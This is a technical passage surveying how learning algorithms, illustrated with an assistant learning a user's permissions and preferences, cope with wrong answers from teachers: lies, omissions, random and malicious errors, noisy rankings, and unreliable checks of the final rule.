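This argument also depends on every stage ending. During a stage, all the replies fit the real rule with the wrongly answered cases reversed. If the ordinary learner can learn this altered rule, it will eventually propose the rule, and the counterexample will reveal a lie. LearnAnyway therefore requires a class that is closed under finite exceptions, meaning that reversing any finite number of cases in a rule gives another rule in the class. The new rule's description must also not be much longer than the old one's. Finite automata and decision trees meet these conditions.

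Monotone DNF does not. The example worked because refusing 1100 happens to leave a monotone rule. Suppose instead that the user's only lie is to say the assistant may empty the trash for good (0100). The assistant removes one feature after another until only "free" is left, and proposes that anything free is permitted. The user objects that permanently deleting one newsletter is not allowed, even though the assistant has done so before (0111). The assistant never asked about that case, so it finds no contradiction and doesn't restart. Angluin's method also has no step for correcting a hypothesis that permits too much, because perfect answers never lead to one.

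Angluin and colleagues wrote a separate algorithm for monotone rules that learns more from each counterexample. Under such a rule, if an action that is free, small and familiar is forbidden, so is every action with only some of those features. That includes emptying the trash, so the algorithm overrules the user's earlier answer about it, deletes the term "free" and continues without restarting.

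Lies still appear to require far more queries than omissions. For a five-term rule over 20 features with ten lies, the analysis gives at most 206 equivalence queries and about 43,000 membership queries. With ten omissions, the limits are 16 and 300. False refusals account for most of the difference, because refusing one permitted case can create a spurious term for each feature that could be added to it. In the example, refusing 1100 created two spurious terms. These figures are only upper bounds, and Angluin and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could come closer to the limits for omissions.

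### The check has to be right

Another user might really object to having the whole inbox labelled. That user would truthfully give the same answers to membership queries as the user who misunderstands labels, because the one who misunderstands answers wrongly in the only case where their rules differ. The assistant therefore can't tell the two users apart with any number of membership queries, and it learns which one it has only from the reply at step 7.

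The guarantees for malicious errors therefore depend on correct answers to equivalence queries. If the user mistakenly approves the hypothesis at step 7, the assistant stops with the wrong rule. A false counterexample is just as harmful, because LearnAnyway puts it on the list and never asks about that case again.

This is a lot to expect of a person. At step 7, the user has to tell the assistant that it is allowed to label the whole inbox, although they have just refused this because of their false belief. They might not do so until they notice that a labelled message is still in the inbox.

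The answers and the checks can come from different sources. Chen and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that must learn a new city's driving conventions. A language model judges whether example journeys follow the conventions, and a driving simulator searches for journeys on which the proposed rule fails. But the simulator would repeat the language model's mistakes unless it had its own correct standard to test against.

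### Lies compared with omissions

A learner that can handle a given number of lies can also handle the same number of omissions, by replacing each "I don't know" with a guess. The reverse isn't true, as Angluin and colleagues showed with another addressing problem. In an example of this problem, there are 20 switches, exactly four of which are on, and 4,845 lockers, one for each possible set of four switches. The assistant must find out which switches are on and which locker goes with them.

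If the user can't say how four of the switches are set, the assistant asks about all 20 and is left with at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations. It can try these one at a time with equivalence queries, for a total of 36 queries. But a user who may lie about four switches can say that all 20 are off. Those answers reveal nothing, and each further query can rule out only one locker, so the assistant may need 4,844 queries. In general, with m switches of which ℓ are on, the two figures are

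m + 2^ℓ with ℓ omissions, and C(m, ℓ) − 1 with ℓ lies.

The learner knows which switches the user left out, but the lies could be about any four of the 20.

As with the 512 lockers, the difficulty disappears if the assistant may propose rules it knows are false. Five equivalence queries are then enough, with no membership queries.

This example doesn't show that lies can make an efficiently learnable class unlearnable, because the number of queries needed with omissions also grows exponentially with ℓ. Angluin and colleagues asked whether any class can be learned efficiently despite omissions but not despite lies, and the example leaves that question open.

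Bisht, Bshouty and Khoury (2004), in *Learning with Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, proved that if a class is closed under projection and can be learned efficiently from perfect answers, it can also be learned efficiently despite omissions or lies. A class is closed under projection if fixing the value of a feature in any of its rules always gives another rule in the class. Monotone DNF is closed under projection. For example, if the assistant considers only free actions, the rule (undoable AND free) OR (small AND familiar) becomes undoable OR (small AND familiar), which is still monotone. Lies may increase the number of queries needed to learn such a class, but that number need not grow exponentially with the number of lies.

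### When the wrong answers are scattered at random

It is often unrealistic to assume that a user gives only a small, fixed number of wrong answers. Twenty binary features define about a million kinds of action, so a user who misjudges 8% of them has about 84,000 wrong answers to give, and no assistant could restart that often. But if the errors fall at random, the learner can average the answers to many related questions and may not need equivalence queries.

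Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman (2001), in *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise*, show how to correct such averages when the error rate is known. Suppose a user permanently misjudges a random 16% of cases, and the assistant wants to know what share of familiar actions the user permits. It asks about many different familiar actions and gets a "yes" to 63.6% of them. If the true share is s, then

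0.84s + 0.16(1 − s) = 0.636

and s is 70%. The assistant still doesn't know which answers were wrong, but it doesn't need to. Getting the same precision takes somewhat more than twice as many questions as it would with a perfect teacher.

The persistence of the errors makes no difference here, because the learner has no reason to ask the same question twice. With 40 features, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen cases include a repeat is less than one in two million.

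To learn a whole rule, Jackson and colleagues look for sets of features where knowing whether an odd or even number are present predicts the answer slightly better than chance. They choose each new predictor by giving more weight to the cases that the earlier ones got wrong, then combine the predictors by majority vote.

Jackson got this step wrong in an earlier analysis, concluding that because errors in the answers do not change the first predictor, they would not change the later ones either. But when the teacher's answer is wrong, a correct prediction is counted as a failure, which distorts the weights for the next round. The 2001 method prevents this by correcting the averages in every round.

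The corrected method can efficiently learn DNF rules, including those that contain "not", from membership queries alone, but the result is guaranteed only to be right about most cases drawn uniformly at random. A rule that is right about 99.9% of all possible actions could still be wrong about every action that empties a bank account. The learner's confidence is also limited, because the teacher could by chance be wrong about every case, and the answers would then match those of a perfect teacher of the opposite rule. The chance of this is about seven in 10,000 with only two features and an error rate of 16%, and negligible with 20 features.

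People's errors tend to cluster at the border of a concept, as with Lang and Baum's digits. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, therefore let the teacher answer wrongly anywhere near the border and assume that typical cases lie elsewhere. They extended one of Baum's algorithms to learn, despite such errors, rules that require two different weighted totals of the features to be high enough. The learner may still be wrong about cases near the border, but under that assumption it will rarely encounter them.

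### Comparing many continuations

Averaging works differently for finite automata, which accept or reject a sequence depending on the state they end in. Suppose an automaton accepts the sequences that contain an even number of a's. The sequences "b" and "aa" lead to the same state, so if the same letters are added to the end of both, the automaton accepts both or rejects both. The learner can therefore test whether two sequences lead to the same state by adding many different endings to both, asking about the results, and counting how often the answers disagree.

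If the teacher errs on a random share p of sequences, answers about the same state will disagree 2p(1 − p) of the time. The same formula gives the flip rate in a retest, but here the learner compares answers to different questions. At p = 16%, about 27 out of 100 continuations will disagree by chance. If the states are different and lead to different verdicts on half of all continuations, about 50 will disagree. A learner that concludes the states are different when more than 38 disagree will be wrong about 1% of the time.

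Angluin and colleagues describe an algorithm from the 1990s that learns finite automata despite a high rate of random persistent errors, but guarantees only that the result will be right about most random sequences. Chen and colleagues add equivalence queries to find the exact rule. Their algorithm, CAPAL, compares continuations to decide which sequences share a state, and uses counterexamples from the equivalence queries to correct the verdicts. In one run, the teacher wrongly accepts the single letter "a". CAPAL still finds the two states of the even-number rule but marks both as acceptable. The counterexample "a" corrects the mark, and the next hypothesis is right.

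Chen and colleagues compared CAPAL with LearnAnyway, using perfect equivalence queries and the language model GPT-4o as the teacher. They varied how the model produced its answers.

| How the model answered | Wrong answers | Rules learned by LearnAnyway | Rules learned by CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| directly | 15.6% | 11% | 25% |
| after step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 50% | 57% |
| after reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 71% | 68% |
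| after reasoning with contrasting examples | 4.7% | 71% | 82% |
| by writing a program that answers every query | 1.3% | 79% | 93% |

The success rates are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests the comparison used 28 automata. If so, LearnAnyway's lead in the third row comes from a single automaton, and most of the other differences are small too.

The teacher in the last row is a program that never changes an answer, yet both algorithms did best with it. The number of errors therefore seems to matter more than whether repeating a question could reveal them.

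LearnAnyway's guarantee covers only a limited number of wrong answers, so its failures don't contradict it. A language model can be wrong about a fraction of infinitely many sequences, which puts no limit on its wrong answers, and analysing long counterexamples leads the learner to ask about many new sequences. CAPAL's test handles this better, but it works best when errors are spread evenly over the continuations. The model's errors depended on the question, which may be why CAPAL still failed on three-quarters of the rules when the model answered directly.

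### Ranking when each pair can be compared only once

Answers to comparisons can also be persistent, since an overseer who has judged draft A better than draft B may repeat that judgement when asked again. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied how well a learner can rank n items from only one answer per pair, when each answer has an independent chance of being wrong.

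The learner can't expect to recover the true order. Suppose an overseer compares 100 drafts in pairs and gets 10% of the comparisons wrong. When two drafts are next to each other in the true order, comparing them with a third doesn't help, because both should beat it or both should lose to it. Only the direct comparison shows which is better, and repeating it gives the same answer. There are 99 such pairs, and the overseer will get about ten of them wrong. If the errors were independent each time a question was asked, about 1,500 comparisons would be enough to sort the drafts correctly.

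Instead, Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. If every comparison is equally likely to be wrong, this order also makes the answers most probable. It is unlikely to be far from the true order, because an order that reverses many pairs fits the answers as well as the true one only if at least half of the answers about those pairs are wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the chance of this is less than one in eight million for any particular order that reverses 50 pairs.

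There are so many possible orders that some wrong ones will fit the answers better than the true one. Braverman and Mossel proved that, with high probability, the items' total distance from their true places grows only in proportion to n, the number of items. The average item is therefore off by no more than a fixed number of places, however long the list is. The worst-placed item is off by at most a number of places proportional to log n, so squaring the length of the list only doubles this bound. A number of comparisons proportional to n log n is enough, so the learner doesn't need to compare every pair.

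These results describe how the errors grow as lists get longer, but are not very informative about short ones. At an error rate of 10%, the proof guarantees only that items in a long list are, on average, within about 51 places of their true positions. That guarantee is no help with 100 drafts, because even shuffling them at random would put them only about 33 places out on average. The best-fitting order is probably much more accurate than the proof guarantees.

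Finding that order can also take a long time. The search adds one item at a time and considers only small rearrangements, since no item should be far from its place. The running time is a power of n, but the exponent grows quickly as the answers get closer to coin tosses. Each halving of the teacher's advantage over guessing multiplies the bound on the exponent by 16, or by a little more than eight in Braverman and Mossel's *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009). *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) notes that later algorithms are much faster, but only if the error rate stays a fixed distance below one half.

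That paper also suggests a way to use an imperfect ranking. Its learner classifies a case only when comparisons with items far from it in the ranking determine its class, and otherwise leaves it unclassified. An assistant could likewise discard a draft that ranks far below several acceptable ones, without relying on the order of drafts ranked close together.

All of this assumes that errors about different pairs are independent. If an overseer mistakes length for quality, the errors will all favor the longer draft, and the best-fitting order will rank the drafts by length.

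## When do well-chosen questions lose their advantage over random ones?

In active learning, the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, whereas in passive learning the cases arrive at random. If the answers are always correct, the most informative questions are soon those near the boundary of the concept being learned. People make the most mistakes near that boundary, as they did with Lang and Baum's digits. Random questions are usually easier to answer, but the learner could often have predicted the answers.

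Inconsistent answers near the point where a user is indifferent don't by themselves remove the advantage of well-chosen questions. Suppose an assistant wants to find the surcharge for faster delivery that a user is equally likely to accept or refuse, and the user's answers follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Answers at that surcharge are the most sensitive to changes in the offer. Making the offer 0.1 units better raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 52.5%. At a surcharge so low that the user already accepts 95.3% of the time, the same improvement raises the chance only to 95.7%. Estimating the 50% surcharge to within half a unit, with 95% confidence, therefore takes about 60 answers if the assistant asks about that surcharge and about 340 if it asks about the lower one.

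This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, that the user's utilities stay fixed, and that the learner has the right model of them. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who break these assumptions.

### Simulated people who change, waver or follow other rules

Keswani and colleagues compared two active methods with questions drawn at random, averaging the results over 50 simulated people. Most of these simulated people judged pairs of cases by adding up weighted features, as a participant in the kidney studies might. The number of features ranged from 3 to 15. The learner asked 5 to 50 questions and fitted a linear model, which was then tested on 1,000 new pairs.

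The simpler active method, here called nearest-tie, selects the pair that its current model rates most nearly equal. The other method is Bayesian. It uses a range of plausible weights and scores each question by how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and one gives option A an 84% chance of being chosen while the other gives it 16%. The overall chance is 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the weights would reduce this to 0.63 bits, so the question scores 0.37. If both sets of weights instead give option A a 50% chance, the question scores zero, but the nearest-tie method would rank it equally with the first.

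| Simulated person | Active methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| stable weights, no errors | both ahead in every case |
| drops all but the most important of 5 features after 10 comparisons | Bayesian ahead within 10 more comparisons, nearest-tie later |
| makes the same change with 10 features, after 20 or 30 comparisons | both level or behind up to the 50th comparison |
| switches to entirely new weights, 5 features | Bayesian ahead within 20 more comparisons |
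| switches to entirely new weights, 10 features | both level or behind |
| follows if-then rules, few features | both level or behind |
| follows if-then rules, many features | Bayesian slightly ahead after 30 comparisons |
| lets a few features affect each other's weight | both can be ahead after 30 comparisons |
| relies on many features the learner can't see | little difference |
| makes random errors after weighing the options | Bayesian ahead even with much noise, nearest-tie only with little |
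| draws slightly different weights for each comparison | both level at almost every noise level |

The active methods did better than random questions until the person's preferences changed. Afterwards they kept fitting the old answers and using them to choose new questions, so they asked about distinctions that might no longer matter. Smaller changes did less harm, and both methods recovered well when the person kept the four most important features. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving them less weight, but a learner would have to know that the early answers are the unstable ones. The choices alone may not show this, as with the kidney participants who came to rely on fewer features.

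The if-then rules cause a different problem, because a linear model can't represent them. If someone cares only whether a patient is over 50, no weight on age can reproduce their choices. Extra questions help the learner find the best linear approximation, but a question that improves the approximation may not help it learn what the person cares about.

The last two rows of the table both describe noise, but only one kind removed the Bayesian method's advantage. When errors arise after the person has weighed the options, the learner can pick two patients who differ greatly on several features but are nearly equal overall. A small change in one weight is then enough to change which patient the person favors, while the noise stays the same size. If the weights themselves vary, the large differences multiply the noise too, so the learner gains nothing by choosing them. An overseer who cares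 about accuracy on some days and brevity on others is more like someone whose weights vary.

The two kinds of noise also differed in amount. If features are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a person who weighs five features gets about 12% of random comparisons wrong with the first kind at level 2, and about 21% wrong with the second kind, varying weights, at level 1. This difference can't explain the whole result, because varying weights also removed most of the advantage of well-chosen questions at lower noise levels.

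### When noise makes good questions more valuable

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) found that noise increased the relative benefit of active questions. The study simulated 30 users of an assistive robot, who compared each new way of controlling the robot with the previous one. The learner had to estimate both how much each user valued eight outcomes, such as effort, and how the robot's settings affected those outcomes.

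Reducing the error on new pairs to 10% took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with a method that scores questions as Keswani and colleagues' Bayesian method does, and 413 with Park and Collins's own method. Park and Collins's method estimates how much each question would reduce uncertainty about a whole set of close comparisons, including uncertainty about what the robot's settings will do. More noise increased the number of questions needed with every method, but by a larger factor with random questions.

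The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Park and Collins's users wavered only when options were close. On a scale from 0 to 1, they reversed their preference 24% of the time when the options differed by 0.02, 8% at 0.04 and 0.2% at 0.08. Keswani and colleagues' Bayesian method also tolerated this kind of noise. The users' values stayed the same even as their responses to the robot changed with familiarity. The learner's model was also flexible enough to represent their preferences. When Park and Collins replaced it with a linear model, the error stayed above 10%, and hiding features that mattered to the users increased the error sharply.

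In Park and Collins's tests, choosing questions by the standard Bayesian score sometimes worked less well than choosing them at random. The score did worse on the easiest pairs and needed more questions when the number of outcomes was highest. Park and Collins think it favored combinations with little data, where plausible models disagree only because none of them has enough data to predict reliably. Their own method still did better than random choice, but they have not yet tested it on people.

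### How fast the advantage shrinks

The benefit of choosing questions depends on how sharply the user's answers change at the border between yes and no. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe this sharpness with a number κ. Suppose the chance that a user approves a purchase crosses 50% at some spending limit. At a distance x from the limit, the chance differs from 50% by an amount proportional to x^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the chance jumps at the limit, say from 84% to 16%. If κ is 2, it crosses 50% in a straight line, as the Bradley–Terry curve does near a tie. At higher values of κ, it flattens out near the limit, and the user has hardly any preference between approving and refusing over a wide range of amounts.

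With n answers, the learner's excess error, meaning how much more often it goes wrong than the best possible limit would, can at best shrink in proportion to

n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) with chosen questions, and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) with random ones.

The table shows how many times more answers it takes to cut the excess error to a tenth.

| κ | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | 32 |
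| 3 | 22 | 46 |
| 5 | 40 | 63 |
| very large | 100 | 100 |

When κ is 1, the advantage of chosen questions is much larger still, because each tenfold improvement takes only a fixed number of extra questions. The advantage disappears as κ grows. Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely value in practice, because small errors in measuring the features smooth out any jump.

With several features, the border becomes a surface and both kinds of learner need many more answers. For five features and an irregular border, cutting the error to a tenth when κ is 2 takes 1,000 times as many questions if they are chosen, or 3,200 times as many if they are random. The ratio between the two is the same as with one feature, but either way there are too many questions for a person to practically answer.

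These rates are the best any method could achieve, but *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) points out that Castro and Nowak's method for thresholds needs to know how the noise behaves near the border. Later results depend on what else the learner may assume. Hanneke and Yang (2014) prove in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that, under noise of this general kind, active learning eventually needs fewer answers than passive learning if the learner chooses from a fixed class of limited complexity. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) considers much less restricted rules and allows whole regions in which both answers are equally likely. Under these conditions, no active method can improve on the passive rate if cases are spread almost evenly. In such a region, the learner has no good way to tell complete indifference from a slight preference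 that more questions would reveal.

### When few real cases lie near the border

Blum, Chalasani and colleagues' model of unreliable boundary queries assumes that few real cases lie near the border, so wrong answers there do little harm. Suppose a user's spending limit is $30, and their answers can be wrong for any amount between $25 and $35, even when a question is repeated. An ordinary halving search in whole dollars may settle on the wrong limit, but that limit will be within a dollar of this range, because every yes comes from an amount of $35 or less and every no from an amount of $25 or more. The search needs no extra questions, and its result is right for a $10 taxi and a $60 dinner.

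This works because any limit within the unreliable range is good enough, but that isn't true for a user who makes most purchases close to the limit. Rules with several features are also harder to learn, because a learner can cross the border in many places and a wrong answer in one place can mislead it about another. Besides the rules with two weighted totals, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues found methods only for narrow subclasses of monotone DNF.

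### When no candidate rule fits

Agnostic learning is a more demanding model that doesn't assume the target is among the learner's candidates. Suppose the assistant considers only monotone rules, but the user objects to the ninth repetition of a familiar action. If the best monotone rule disagrees with the user on 5% of real cases, an agnostic learner has to find a rule that disagrees on at most slightly more than 5%. Those disagreements may fall anywhere, so the problem is equivalent to learning from a teacher whose errors are chosen by an adversary.

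Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proved that membership queries do not make any more classes efficiently learnable in agnostic learning if the method must work for every distribution of real cases. His proof turns any successful query learner into one that asks no questions of its own. The new learner collects answers about a random sample of real cases and runs the query learner as though those were the only cases. It answers the query learner's questions about sampled cases with the recorded answers and all other questions with "yes".

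The invented answers do no harm, because only cases in the sample occur in this imaginary world and count towards the error there. The query learner must work in every possible world, including this one, so it finds a rule that is nearly the best for the sample. If the sample is large enough, that rule is also nearly the best for real cases. With a million candidate rules, about 3,500 random answers are enough to estimate every rule's disagreement rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The theorem concerns which classes a learner can handle in a reasonable time, so queries might still reduce the number of answers needed.

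The proof doesn't work when the distribution of cases is fixed in advance, because the learner can no longer treat its sample as the full set of possible cases. For cases drawn uniformly at random, Feldman constructed rules that a learner can find with queries but not from random examples. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and on which much of cryptography relies. Each case has two parts. The first determines a seemingly random bit that may reverse the answer, and the second contains a clue to a secret key. Random examples almost never share the same first part, so their answers look random. A learner that can choose its cases keeps the first part fixed and varies the second, which reveals the key even if nearly half the answers are wrong.

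Users' preferences are unlikely to have this structure, so the result shows only that queries can help. *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* gives a more practical sense of what the errors have to look like. In it, Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos study rules that permit an action if a weighted total of its features is high enough. Their learner asks about many cases at once, for example whether its current rule gets at least 12 of 100 listed actions wrong. Earlier methods asked only whether a group contained any mistake, but if 10% of the recorded answers are wrong at random, a group of 50 will contain one 99.5% of the time.

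If each case has its own fixed chance of error, below some limit under one half, the number of these counting questions grows only with the cube of log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted excess error. Reducing ε from 10% to one in a million multiplies that cube by 216. If the errors can fall anywhere, as in agnostic learning, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, which the same reduction multiplies by 100,000. The number grows this fast even when each candidate rule permits just one action. A learner that accepts a fixed multiple of the best rule's error can still learn with few questions, but Kontonis and colleagues' method for this takes exponential time. Their questions also require exact counts over large groups of cases, which few people could give.

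### Questions that people can make sense of

One remedy is to keep questions close to cases that occur in practice. In *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012) let the learner change only a few features of a real example. A doctor can probably interpret a patient's record with two altered entries, but might not be able to interpret one that a program has invented. Most of their methods change a number of features proportional to log n, where n is the total number of features. They also assume that changing one feature never alters how common a case is by more than a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, a case with four changes is at most 16 times rarer than the original.

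Even local queries, which here change a single feature of a real example, can help. Suppose a rule depends on whether an odd number of certain features are present, and the user always misjudges the same randomly chosen 16% of cases. The learner changes the same feature in many real examples and compares the user's answers before and after each change. The answers differ about 73% of the time if the feature matters and 27% if it doesn't. Learning such rules from random examples alone is notoriously difficult when the answers contain errors. Awasthi and colleagues also show that small decision trees can be learned with local queries despite persistent random errors.

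Local queries avoid meaningless cases but not borderline ones, which often result from changing the one feature that reverses the person's answer. Awasthi and colleagues also prove that local queries don't help with agnostic learning, where all of the learner's candidates may be wrong, if the number of changed features stays fixed as the total number of features grows. This holds even when cases are uniformly distributed.

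Another remedy is to tell people what a question is about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied a robot that had learned to carry coffee from demonstrations that neglected one feature of the task, such as keeping away from people. The method discards what the robot inferred about that feature and directs questions at it. In simulations, the learned behaviour after five questions was 13% better than with a standard active method, and the method also outperformed random questions.

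Merker and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people, with and without a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about. Both the targeting and the explanation improved the result, and participants found the explained questions easier to answer. However, the researchers had told participants what the robot's goals should be, so the study measured how well people conveyed an assigned goal. They also gave the method the correct neglected feature and did not include a group that answered random questions.

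Explanations that name a feature can narrow the answers too much. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked early and then declined when every question told the person to consider only that feature. From these answers, the system can learn how the person feels about distance from people, but not how much spilled coffee they would accept to increase it. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

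### Keeping some questions random

Random questions also show how accurate a model is on ordinary cases. Its error rate on chosen questions is a poor guide to this, because most of them are close calls. Castro and Nowak note that early answers often mislead practical active learners, which can end up performing worse than passive ones as answers accumulate. Feldman's query learner uses queries to produce candidate rules, but it picks the final one by testing them all on random examples.

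Suppose retests suggest that a user errs on 8% of ordinary questions. A correct model's predictions should then differ from the user's answers on about 8 of 100 randomly chosen questions. Chance would produce 20 or more mismatches in only about one of 9,000 such tests, so if there are 20, the user's preferences may have changed or the model may be unable to represent them. This check adds fairly few questions. If Park and Collins's learner had made every fifth question random and learned nothing from those answers, it would have needed about 516 questions instead of 413, still far fewer than 958.

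A learner can therefore begin with random questions, repeat some of them on another day, and test its model on answers it hasn't used. It should switch to chosen questions if the person changes their answers mainly on close calls, the answers don't drift between sessions, and the model predicts new answers about as well as the retest error rate allows. Choosing questions by the Bayesian score is then better than choosing the one nearest a tie, especially with few features. If the model predicts much worse than the retest error rate allows, the learner should keep asking random questions while it looks for missing features or a better kind of model. If the answers drift, it should also give older ones less weight.

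## What if the teacher also errs when checking the result?

Algorithms such as LearnAnyway can tolerate wrong answers about single cases because the teacher later checks a complete rule and corrects it truthfully. Few people could do this reliably. With 20 yes/no features, a user who spent one second on each kind of action would need 12 days to check them all. Reading the rule is quicker, but the user then has to notice that a short phrase like "anything free that can be undone" covers something they would object to.

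*Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) describes programs that learn the constraints of a puzzle or timetable by asking whether complete or partial solutions are acceptable. They don't use equivalence queries because users would find them too hard. The version that asked the fewest questions needed 5,101 to learn the 810 constraints of a Sudoku, and its guarantee holds only if every answer is correct.

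### Checking a sample

Angluin's substitute is to test the hypothesis on random cases. The learner draws actions as often as they occur in practice and asks the user to classify each one. If the user disagrees with the hypothesis, that case becomes the counterexample. If the whole sample produces no disagreement, the learner stops. The i-th check needs

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

cases, where ε is the error rate the learner may leave behind and δ is the chance of leaving more. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 369 cases for the first check, 439 for the second and 716 for the sixth.

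A hypothesis that is wrong on more than 1% of cases has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a check of 369 sampled cases, which is half of δ. Each later check samples more cases, so the second adds at most a quarter of δ to the risk, the third an eighth, and so on. The total risk of accepting such a hypothesis therefore stays below 5% however many checks the learner makes. Learning a five-term rule, with up to six checks, takes at most 3,256 sampled cases, and usually fewer because a failed check ends at the first disagreement.

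Passing such a test is weaker than a true approval, because a sample of 369 has about a 96% chance of missing a kind of action that comes up once in 10,000 cases.

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) studies a type of question that covers more than one case but less than the whole policy. In a local equivalence query, the learner asks whether its rule is right about every case within a few changes of a real example. This matters when someone may alter cases to fool the system, as a spammer might. Gourdeau proved that, for many classes of rules, no learner can guarantee success for every distribution of cases unless the query covers at least as many changes as the attacker can make. If the attacker can change up to three of 20 features, each query covers 1,351 cases, which is again a lot for a person to inspect.

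### An auditor who is wrong 5% of the time

If the user misjudges a random 5% of the sampled cases, they will dispute even a perfect hypothesis after about 20 cases on average. The chance that they check all 369 cases without disputing one is about six in a billion. Angluin's procedure would almost never stop, and it would treat each mistaken answer as correct information about the target.

The learner has to count disagreements instead. If the hypothesis is wrong on a share e of cases, the user disagrees with it when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of

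0.95e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.05 + 0.9e

A perfect hypothesis therefore produces 5% disagreement, and one that is wrong on 1% of cases produces 5.9%. In a sample of n cases, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 0.218/√n for the perfect hypothesis and 0.236/√n for the other. To keep the risk of confusing them at 5% in either direction, the learner needs a cutoff 1.645 standard deviations from both, so

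1.645 × (0.218 + 0.236) / √n = 0.009

and n is about 6,900. The learner would then expect 345 disagreements with a perfect hypothesis and 407 with the faulty one. With an auditor who never erred, about 300 cases would be enough.

The calculation also assumes that the learner knows the user's error rate almost exactly. If the rate is really 6%, a perfect hypothesis will look worse than the faulty one did. Estimating the rate to within half of the 0.9-point gap would take about 5,000 repeated questions, and even then, repetition wouldn't reveal mistakes the user makes consistently.

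If the user's errors are independent each time a question is asked, an audit takes only about 370 questions. The learner samples 350 cases, repeats only the ones the user disputes, and accepts a counterexample if the user gives the same answer three times in a row. A perfect hypothesis fails this test about 4% of the time, and one that is wrong on 1% of cases passes about 5% of the time. Persistent errors push the number of questions into the thousands, unless a second person who doesn't share the user's misunderstandings can recheck the disputed cases. An audit by the same user also won't find mistakes copied into the hypothesis from that user's earlier answers.

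### When the errors fall in the worst places

A larger sample eventually overcomes random errors, but it can't overcome malicious ones. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any class of rules, a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if the rate of malicious errors is less than

ε / (1 + ε)

With 5% malicious errors, no learner can guarantee an error rate better than 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

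In this model, the learner receives examples of permitted and forbidden actions, and an adversary replaces a share of each with cases it chooses. Two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben, both let the assistant archive newsletters and forbid it to empty the trash. Ana also permits labelling messages but forbids declining meetings, while Ben does the reverse. For each user, the disputed action they permit makes up 5.3% of the permitted cases, and the one they forbid makes up 5.3% of the forbidden cases.

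If the user is Ana, the adversary replaces 5% of the permitted examples with declined meetings. The learner then sees 90% archiving, 5% labelling and 5% declining. If the user is Ben, the adversary inserts labelling instead, and the learner sees the same mixture. The adversary can make the forbidden examples match in the same way. Whatever the learner decides about labelling will be wrong for either Ana or Ben, and more examples can't show which user it has.

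This adversary chooses the cases as well as the labels, which is a suitable assumption when the learner relies on examples people volunteer. A learner gains little by drawing the cases itself if the user misjudges the 5% of them where errors do the most harm. For example, suppose two rules differ on 10% of cases, and the user answers half of those cases according to one rule and half according to the other. Either rule could be the target, and any hypothesis will be wrong on at least 5% of cases under one of them.

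The limit is a minimum error rate, and the general guarantee is weaker. Kearns and Li showed that a rule with close to the fewest disagreements with a large sample has an error rate of at most ε if malicious errors are rarer than ε/4. With 5% malicious errors, that guarantees only that the error rate is no more than about 20%, and finding such a rule may take exponential time.

Errors mislead a learner far more easily if it sees only approvals. Suppose the user's rule requires just one of 20 features, and the assistant must find out which. Of the approved actions it sees, 90% have all 20 features and 10% lack one of the 19 that don't matter. The only clue is that no approved action lacks the required feature. An adversary can erase this clue by faking about one approval in 190. Random mistakes can also erase it if the forbidden actions that come up all lack only that feature. The assistant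 therefore needs to see refusals as well.

### Corrections that may be wrong

Some algorithms tolerate errors in the user's corrections. In Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (2017), the learner proposes a complete solution, and the user either accepts it or improves it slightly. Each response is correct with a fixed probability above one half, and the wrong ones can be as misleading as possible. A correct improvement must be a step on a shortest route from the proposal to the target. In a ranking, for example, swapping two adjacent items that are in the wrong order is always such a step.

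The user doesn't have to inspect the whole ranking to give this kind of answer. If someone skips the first three search results and clicks on the fourth, the learner can infer that the fourth belongs above the other three.

The learner reweights the candidates after each response, as in the search for a spending limit, and proposes one near the middle of the remaining weight. In this example, the user's real ranking of three drafts is B, C, A, and the learner assumes a 5% error rate.

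| Ranking proposed | User's response | B, A, C | B, C, A (correct) | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| A, B, C | B belongs above A | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| B, C, A | C belongs above B (wrong) | 4% | 4% | 82% |
| C, B, A | B belongs above C | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| B, C, A | accepted | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The wrong correction wastes two rounds, because the next correction cancels it. Two rankings have each held more than half the weight at some point, so the learner shows each one to the user 14 more times, for 95% confidence, and keeps the one that the user accepts at least half the time. This final step works only if the user's errors are independent from one showing to the next.

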